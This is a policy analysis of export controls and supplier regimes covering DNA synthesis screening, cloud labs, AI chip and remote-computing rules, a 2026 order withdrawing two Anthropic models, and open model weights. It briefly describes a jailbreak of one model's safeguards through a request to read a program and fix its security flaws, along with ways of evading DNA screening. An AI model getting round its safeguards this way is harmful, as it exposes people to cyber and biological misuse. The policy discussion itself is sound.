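|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor chemicals | Chemical manufacturers and dealers | 91 precursors | Left to national law | DNA rules do not apply |
| Synthetic DNA | Companies that take orders online | Genetic material of listed pathogens | Left to national law | US policy for federally funded buyers; guidance in Britain |
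| Benchtop DNA synthesizers | Equipment makers and resellers | Automated machines above a set length of DNA, and some software | Left to national law | The same US policy, for new machines |
| Remote laboratories | Firms that run experiments for online customers | No entry for the service itself | Left to national law | Rules on the DNA and machines the laboratory buys |

Precursor chemicals are the most familiar case, and the group still adds to its list. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Chemicals and Biological Agents Updated* reports that the United States put several additions into effect on 23 December 2024, including another precursor and machines that make peptides (short chains of amino acids). The rule carried out decisions from four meetings (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). The first was in Rome in February 2023, so some decisions took 22 months to take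 effect in the United States.

The Australia Group controls genetic material, including synthetic DNA, as well as whole organisms. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions from 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023) records that the entry for viruses now includes any gene specific to a listed virus and the products that cells make from such a gene. The older wording referred only to the risk from the genetic sequence itself. A company therefore needs a licence to send such a gene abroad, even if the package contains no living virus.

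Benchtop synthesizers make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so after the sale no outside company sees what the buyer produces. In 2021 the American control applied to automated machines designed to make strands of more than 1,500 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA) with an error rate below 5 percent, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Expands Export Controls Related to Certain Life Sciences Software*. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) has a lower threshold of 500 nucleotides and no error-rate condition, so it covers many more machines.

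The group also controls software for these synthesizers that can turn digital sequence data into working genetic elements. It agreed on this at a virtual meeting in May 2021 and adopted it by the silence procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2021) shows that the United States had a rule in place that October. Five months is fast for a regime, and the software entry is a useful precedent for controlling something that isn't physically shipped.

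Remote laboratories, often called cloud labs, fit the rules least well. A customer sends instructions over the internet, and the laboratory's staff or robots carry out the experiment. If a customer abroad uses a fermenter on the control list this way, nobody exports the fermenter, because it never leaves the building. The laboratory may still need a licence to send back a listed organism or controlled know-how, since the group's definition of technology includes training and consulting. Otherwise, the customer has used listed equipment without importing it. In 2025, Brockmann and two colleagues at SIPRI examined such laboratories as a challenge for export control. Brockmann reports that in fields that change this quickly, many governments prefer outreach to firms and catch-all controls over new list entries.

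### When the buyer and seller are in the same country

The Australia Group defines an export as a shipment or transmission "out of the country". If a laboratory in Boston orders DNA from a company in California, the order is not an export, so no licensing officer sees it, even if the sequence belongs to a virus on the group's list. The gap is wider in the EU, where most dual-use goods move freely among 27 countries.

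Export controls do not cover sales within a country. This mattered less when the main danger was a government such as Iraq's, which had to import what its own industry could not make. Terrorists may live in the same country as their suppliers. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, bought chemicals inside Japan through its own front companies. Japan was in the Australia Group, but membership did not restrict those sales. The group has since added counterterrorism to its aims, but it still works by controlling transfers between countries. If AI mainly helps individuals and small groups, more of the danger will come from buyers whom export law does not cover.

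DNA screening can cover domestic buyers because the supplier checks each order. Software compares the requested sequence with sequences known to be dangerous, and the company verifies the customer's identity. If either check raises a concern, someone investigates before the order ships.

Private firms began screening DNA orders long before governments required it. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the practice to 2002, when scientists showed they could make poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Firms had screening software by the mid-2000s, but its use was voluntary and had gaps. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, a 2026 forum essay, reports that in 2006 a Guardian journalist bought a piece of modified smallpox DNA by mail order. The supplier had not screened it because it was less than 100 letters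 long. When the essay was written, no country legally required DNA suppliers to screen orders or check customers.

The United States came closest, by attaching conditions to research money. Its April 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that declared they were screening. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, President Trump ordered agencies in May 2025 to revise or replace it. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline.

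NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and synthesizers from certified suppliers once the new policy takes full effect in October 2027. These suppliers must screen any order that is at least 50 nucleotides long, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They also have to check who their customers are, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesizers must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

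This improves on self-declaration, but a privately funded laboratory can still buy from a company that doesn't screen. Companies that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A later president can also change the policy without Congress.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, summarises further objections that biosecurity experts shared with the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that buyers could split an order into pieces too short for the rule to cover and spread them among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back machines already in laboratories but doesn't require them to. She adds that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford calls mandatory verification solid progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so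 quickly.

Britain has published *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. By January 2026 the European Commission had included screening in its proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. New Zealand is also working on screening.

### Sequences that no list names

Screening DNA orders against a list of pathogens works when an order closely matches a gene from one of them. AI design tools make this less reliable because they can generate a design for a protein that might act like a known toxin but has a different sequence. The DNA that encodes it may not resemble anything in a screener's database. Export officials would have a similar difficulty, since it is hard to say that a redesigned gene is "specific" to a listed virus.

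The evidence so far is mixed but fairly encouraging. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four screening tools, all recently updated to counter AI redesign, on fragments of redesigned proteins of concern. Two tools reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgraded versions of the other two improved. But the test used variants of known proteins. A harmful protein with no known relative would presumably be much harder to recognise, and Horvitz argues that the field urgently needs other methods. Anyone who designs such a protein must also test whether it works, which takes laboratory skill that the software doesn't supply.

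NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a different approach, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio. This prototype puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function, so that a DNA company can tell where a design came from. It should help only with designs from tools whose developers add the mark.

Screening can adapt faster than control lists because developers can update their software without waiting for a plenary meeting. NIST will maintain its own list of dangerous sequences and will test screeners and suppliers with trial orders, so the government can judge a tool by what it catches. Customer checks are a useful backup, since they don't depend on recognising the sequence. A catch-all control would be less useful, because it works only once someone is suspicious.

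### What the Australia Group has done about AI

The Australia Group has said little publicly about AI. After its July 2025 plenary in Sydney, it reported that participants had discussed emerging technology, including AI, and "noted both its benefits and risks" (Australia Group, 2025). The chair's statement from Paris in June 2026 repeats that sentence almost word for word. The group announced no control aimed at AI on either occasion. Participants at both meetings also discussed how to enforce controls on intangible transfers, which would matter for AI-generated advice or designs, but they published no guidance on applying those controls to AI.

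The repetition suggests that the group made little progress that year, at least in public, despite the appeal in The Strategist between the two meetings. Besides the need for consensus, Brockmann points out that governments don't want to hold back a promising industry, and that it is hard to write a technical definition for something still changing. The group does have a permanent meeting of technical experts on new technologies where it could do this work.

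The group has done more about equipment. Its lower threshold for DNA synthesizers and new entry for peptide machines would make sense if participants expected more people to know how to use such machines. But the group has not publicly connected these changes with AI, and they apply only to exports. Its exemption for information in the public domain also limits what it can do about AI advice, since much of what a chatbot tells a beginner comes from published science.

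### Proposals for common rules

The most developed proposals are for national laws. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate in January 2026, and the House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers every provider, reseller and manufacturer, whoever their customers are. In a version of the Senate bill on Cotton's website, the sponsors describe screening as "a stopgap" while the government develops a more comprehensive biosecurity system. Others have made the same argument for supplier regimes.

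Industry mostly supports a law. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers have a commercial reason as well as a public-spirited one, because firms that screen now compete with firms that save money by not screening. AI companies may also welcome rules that put part of the burden on others, though neither motive makes the proposal wrong. Opponents in Congress think voluntary standards are enough, and the House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* promotes a bill that would improve biosecurity "without regulation".

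An American law alone would leave foreign buyers free to order from foreign suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that access to the American market could give suppliers elsewhere a reason to screen, without any diplomacy. That could work quickly for firms that want American customers, but firms that sell only at home or to countries without such rules would have no incentive to screen.

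Governments could instead form a supplier group for DNA, or ask the Australia Group to take on the job. Its 42 countries could agree to require screening of domestic as well as foreign orders, and each would then put that into its own law. Russia could not block the decision. But this would be a large change for a group that has always dealt with exports. The group also doesn't include China, which has a large biotechnology industry. Developing countries that already resent the group could reasonably ask why it should set rules for laboratories that never import anything.

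China might accept common standards from outside the Australia Group. In February 2026 NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly called for mandatory screening of orders and customers, in line with each country's own laws (*Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*, 2026). Neither organisation can commit its government, but the agreement is notable because the US and Chinese governments are in dispute over chip exports.

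Governments could also work through the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that screening is consistent with the treaty because it controls access to prohibited material without hampering peaceful uses. It recommends that the parties recognise this explicitly, start an initiative on best practice, and harmonise international controls with domestic ones. Rules agreed under the convention would have wider legitimacy than those of a suppliers' club, but this would probably be the slowest route, given how long the parties have failed to agree on verification.

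Any common system must also be cheap enough for small suppliers. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* presents the Common Mechanism, shared software meant to lower the cost of adopting screening. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a 2030 target of more than 80 percent of suppliers screening both orders and customers, while legitimate researchers can still get DNA cheaply and easily.

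An 80 percent target leaves a determined buyer other suppliers to try, so Monrad and colleagues also want enough secrecy that such a buyer can't easily tell which ones might let an order through. American policy conflicts with this because the health department will publish a list of certified suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). Researchers need that list to follow the rules, but anyone can also see which companies are missing. Requiring every supplier to screen would remove most of the conflict, at least within one country.

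## Export controls on AI chips, computing services and models

Governments can restrict AI itself as well as the materials it might help someone misuse. Since October 2022 the United States has put export controls on the chips that train and run AI models and on remote use of those chips. It also controlled exports of two of the models for eighteen days in June 2026. The reasoning is partly the same as for supplier regimes: few firms sell the best products, no treaty restricts them, and an exporting government can act at once.

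### Chips, computing and weights compared

Refusing exports works best on items that few firms sell and that buyers can neither copy nor replace. AI chips come close to this. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading ones, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only firm that sells the machines for this. Refusing exports works less well for a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because the weights of even a very large model can fit on a portable drive, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

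| | Suppliers | Copying | Detection | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | One firm for EUV; a few Dutch, Japanese and American firms for most other advanced tools | Takes many years | Fairly easy, since the machines are large and need regular servicing | Older machines, at higher cost |
| Advanced chips | A few designers and mostly one manufacturer | Needs an advanced factory | Hard for small shipments, easier for a large data centre | Weaker legal chips; Chinese chips |
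| Remote computing | Many data centres in many countries | The customer gets results but no chip | No goods cross a border, but the operator has records | Other operators; smuggled chips |
| Model weights | A few companies, as long as the weights stay secret | A perfect copy in hours | Very hard once the file has left the company | Published models |

Controls on the machines should therefore last longest. Secret model weights are also held by only a few organizations, but a single theft or publication can make them widely available. Remote computing poses the same problem for export controls that cloud laboratories pose for the Australia Group.

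### From the 2022 rules to the loosening of 2026

The first American rules, in October 2022, restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* explains. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both its computing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia promptly made versions for China with the same computing speed but slower data exchange. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 of these chips. By then they were no longer legal to export to China, because the United States had dropped the data-exchange limit in October 2023, so computing speed alone could trigger the licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce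 Department's export-control office, said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it wanted to further restrict China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its military.

American controls on chipmaking machines would have achieved much less if Japanese and Dutch firms had kept selling theirs to China. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023, less than four months after the United States issued its rules. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect that July, and the Dutch controls followed in September. This was quick by the standards of the supplier regimes, although Washington was asking two close allies to match rules it had already written. Neither ally's rules named China. In *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, Chen and Tozzi (2026) were still urging the United States to rally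 its partners three years later, so the alignment evidently left gaps.

In December 2024 the United States added controls on more chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its register of foreign buyers that need special licences (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip manufacturers to carry out extra checks, after reports that processors TSMC had made for another customer had ended up in a Huawei product. Manufacturers now have to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise.

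The Biden administration's last major step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with terms that varied by country group. Industry and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it also loosened the controls on China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, up to the level of Nvidia's H200. According to the Federal Register, a seller's shipments of a given chip to China and Macau can total at most half its shipments of that chip to American customers, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users.

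### How the remote-access rule works

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in another country, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* (2026). The Commerce Department allowed this because it had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

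The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, gets around that decision by attaching the restriction to the chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use it to provide a significant amount of computing to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Officials decide applications case by case.

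"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3 would have totaled nearly three times the limit.

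Suppose a data centre operator in Norway wants to rent 1,000 H200s to a company based in Beijing. It needs a licence, even if it bought the chips earlier for other customers, because the rule also covers a later change of use. Renting out 500 would fall below the limit. But if the operator also rented the company 500 at a second site that shares work with the first, the two rentals would count together.

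The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from this provision if the seller files reports. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which the bureau says "has never been enforced".

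Like a catch-all control, the rule depends on what the seller or operator knows about the customer. A Chinese company could rent chips through a firm whose ownership is hard to trace, or rent 700 from each of several unrelated operators. The second method would be more useful for running finished models than for training a large one, because training is difficult across unconnected sites. The bureau has threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. This is harsher than the 2024 rule on quantum computers, which rewarded governments for adopting matching controls.

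### Whether the chip controls work

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. A headline in The Information cited more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China, but that figure does not show how many of the sales were illegal. In 2025 the American research institute CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even the high estimates are small compared with what American companies buy legally, but that many chips could still be enough for several large training runs.

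China's chipmaking has advanced, but more slowly at the most difficult steps. In 2023 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC made a fairly advanced processor for a Huawei phone without EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. If they are right, the controls on EUV machines will have caused a long delay, because ASML has been selling them to other customers for years.

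Chinese companies themselves provide some of the best evidence that the controls slow them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese companies' demand for rented chips abroad also suggests that they could not get enough good ones at home.

Critics argue that denying chips to China gives Chinese buyers a reason to support Chinese suppliers. An essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denial keeps the United States ahead. Every chip a Chinese company can't buy from Nvidia is a possible order for Huawei, which can spend the money on better designs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Huang wants to sell there, however, and American rules were not the only cause, because the Chinese government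 had also been discouraging purchases.

Export controls can both delay a country's technology and push the country to develop its own, as happened with India's cryogenic rocket engine. The chip controls probably slow Chinese AI companies now and will probably leave China with a stronger chip industry later. The performance of Chinese models isn't enough to determine how large either effect is. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, but without the controls they might have been equally good, or Chinese companies might have put less effort into training models efficiently.

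### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

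The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, or way around Fable 5's safeguards, that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular program and fix its security flaws. The company replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it raised a real problem for any supplier control. Withdrawing one model denies foreigners very little if a rival offers the same ability.

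The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available. He may be right, but he also reports that Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards, so the government may have lifted the controls because it had got what it wanted.

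Legally, the order resembled the "informed" trigger of a catch-all control. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes it as a notice that exporting the two models required a licence. It took effect within hours, faster than any other control in this history. It was also badly matched to its purpose. It cut off American customers, whom export controls are not supposed to restrict, and left foreigners free to use competing models.

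The legal basis for the June order was also doubtful. Wiley explains that the Commerce Department had long held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, provided they can't download it. The order treated such access as an export. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, called the controls unprecedented. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), lawyers at Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

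Some officials also see export controls as a way to govern companies at home. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said in October that they could keep AI labs in line (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The administration also has a wider framework for reviewing new models, but it had not published the framework by mid-October, so allies could hardly match it. Outsiders don't know which models it covers, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

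### Why published weights escape control

Anthropic could obey the order because the weights were on computers it controlled. A company that has published a model's weights can't withdraw them, because users have already copied the files. Those users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and run it without the developer knowing. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right points in the chain. The obvious candidates are the decision to publish and the supply of chips for training and running the model.

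American law has mostly left published model weights unrestricted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created the first control-list entry for weights but limited it to certain advanced models whose weights were secret. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes this limit for leaving most open AI development uncontrolled. The rule of November 2026 then deleted the entry, so the United States now has a precedent for restricting a model by letter but no control-list entry for weights.

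The government would face two further difficulties if it tried to restrict the publication of model weights. First, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech in case they do. Second, the best published models are Chinese, and an article in Just Security argues that shutting down American ones would send universities, start-ups and foreign governments to the Chinese ones without slowing China.

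Keeping weights secret doesn't fully protect a model's abilities either. A competitor can ask the model many questions and train another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some American officials proposed restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. A model's answers may also contain technical information that needs an export licence. Another Just Security article points out that the licensing rules assume separate transfers between known parties, while a chatbot produces unlimited new answers for users who may be anonymous.

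### China's draft controls

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that exporters will have to register 40 items in AI, biotechnology and solar power before sending them abroad. This requirement applies until the government adopts a final list.

The draft would require a Chinese company to get permission to install a restricted model on computers overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. The June order to Anthropic took almost the opposite approach, treating a foreigner's use of a model on Anthropic's own service as an export. The Chinese approach is easier to enforce because a company knows where it has installed a model but often doesn't know who is using it. However, it does less to prevent misuse, since someone seeking help with a weapon can get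 it by using the model through a website.

The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. This suits Chinese AI companies, many of which win foreign users by publishing their models' weights. The commerce ministry said one aim is to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. China may also want to keep its most advanced methods from American competitors, much as the United States restricts chip exports to China.

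### The precedent of intrusion software

Governments have found it hard to write export controls for even narrower kinds of software. In December 2013, with Russia's agreement, the Wassenaar Arrangement added an entry on "intrusion software", meaning programs that defeat a device's protections to extract its data or change how it runs. European firms such as Hacking Team had been selling spying tools to repressive governments. The entry controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion programs, and the technology for developing them. The drafters tried not to restrict the programs themselves, which researchers also write and exchange.

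The entry on technology caused most of the trouble. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product may have to send working attack code to prove it, and the entry, read literally, could require a licence for that. When the United States proposed rules to implement the entry in May 2015, security companies and researchers objected so strongly that the government withdrew them and asked to renegotiate. In December 2017 the participants exempted disclosing security flaws and responding to cyber incidents. The American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

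An entry on AI models would face a similar difficulty, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. The dispute over Fable 5 was also about this. Intrusion systems were easier to control in one respect, because a few companies sold them under contract to known customers. A popular model has hundreds of millions of users, most of whom have nothing to do with security.

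The episode also supports listing software, because the Arrangement's corrected entry gives governments a legal basis for blocking a spyware company's sales to a particular buyer. But the correction took four years, and an entry on AI models that took as long to correct would by then describe models no longer in use.

### What a regime with China would require

The Dutch, Japanese and American controls on chipmaking machines are the closest thing AI has to a supplier regime. The three countries sell most of the important machines, and each applies the controls through its own law. But they have no published guidelines and no public rule against one country selling what another has refused to sell. Some of the controls have since spread to other countries through entries in European and British control lists, which governments adopted to get around Russia's veto. The remote-access rule, the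 June order and the Chinese draft each come from a single government.

The American chip rules also differ in purpose from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the United States and the Soviet Union could both join because it was meant to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. The chip rules are meant to keep China behind, so they are more like CoCom, and China can't be expected to join a group that denies it chips. At a workshop that SIPRI (2026) held in Canberra, participants discussed how this use of export controls against rivals had affected the operation and legitimacy of the existing regimes. The chip controls are a stopgap only in a loose sense, because the United States has not proposed an agreement to replace them.

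A regime that included China would have to address a danger that the US and Chinese governments both fear more than helping each other. Such dangers might include terrorists using a model to make a biological weapon, or criminals using one to attack banks or power grids. Both countries supply advanced models, so each could offer the other something, but this is not true of the most advanced chips.

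The United States and China would probably have to leave chips out of a supplier agreement. China would want the chip controls lifted and the United States would refuse, so negotiations covering both chips and models would probably fail over chips. The nuclear suppliers of 1975 made progress by setting aside full-scope safeguards. An AI supplier group could similarly set chips aside and cover only models and users in third countries, though China might still refuse to cooperate while the chip controls continued.

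The two governments would then need to agree on how to define the models they restrict. The AI Diffusion Rule used the amount of computing that went into training, which is easy to state but misses models that achieve the same results with less computing. Testing what a model can do is a better guide, but neither government would want to show the other its most sensitive tests, and a test can miss an ability that users later discover.

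Published model weights would be the hardest issue. If the regime exempted them, as the Chinese draft does, someone refused access to an American model could download a Chinese one only months behind. The participants would therefore have to test the most capable models before publication and agree to withhold those that failed. China would give up more than the United States, because its companies rely more on publishing. It would presumably want something in return.

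The no-undercut rule would also need a new form. A government can notify its partners when it refuses to license a fermenter, but AI companies turn away users themselves, often without knowing their names. American and Chinese companies would have to exchange warnings about attempted misuse without revealing private data or trade secrets. For data centres in third countries, the two governments could borrow from a 2024 American program. It lets a data centre import advanced chips without individual licences if the centre passes a review and its host government gives assurances that the technology will be safe (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

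Even a regime that met all these conditions would cover only foreign users. Export rules would not apply to Americans using American models at home or Chinese users using Chinese models at home, just as they do not apply to domestic buyers of DNA. Both governments now claim the power to license some transfers of models abroad, which they would need to apply common guidelines, but neither has to tell the other when it refuses a license.
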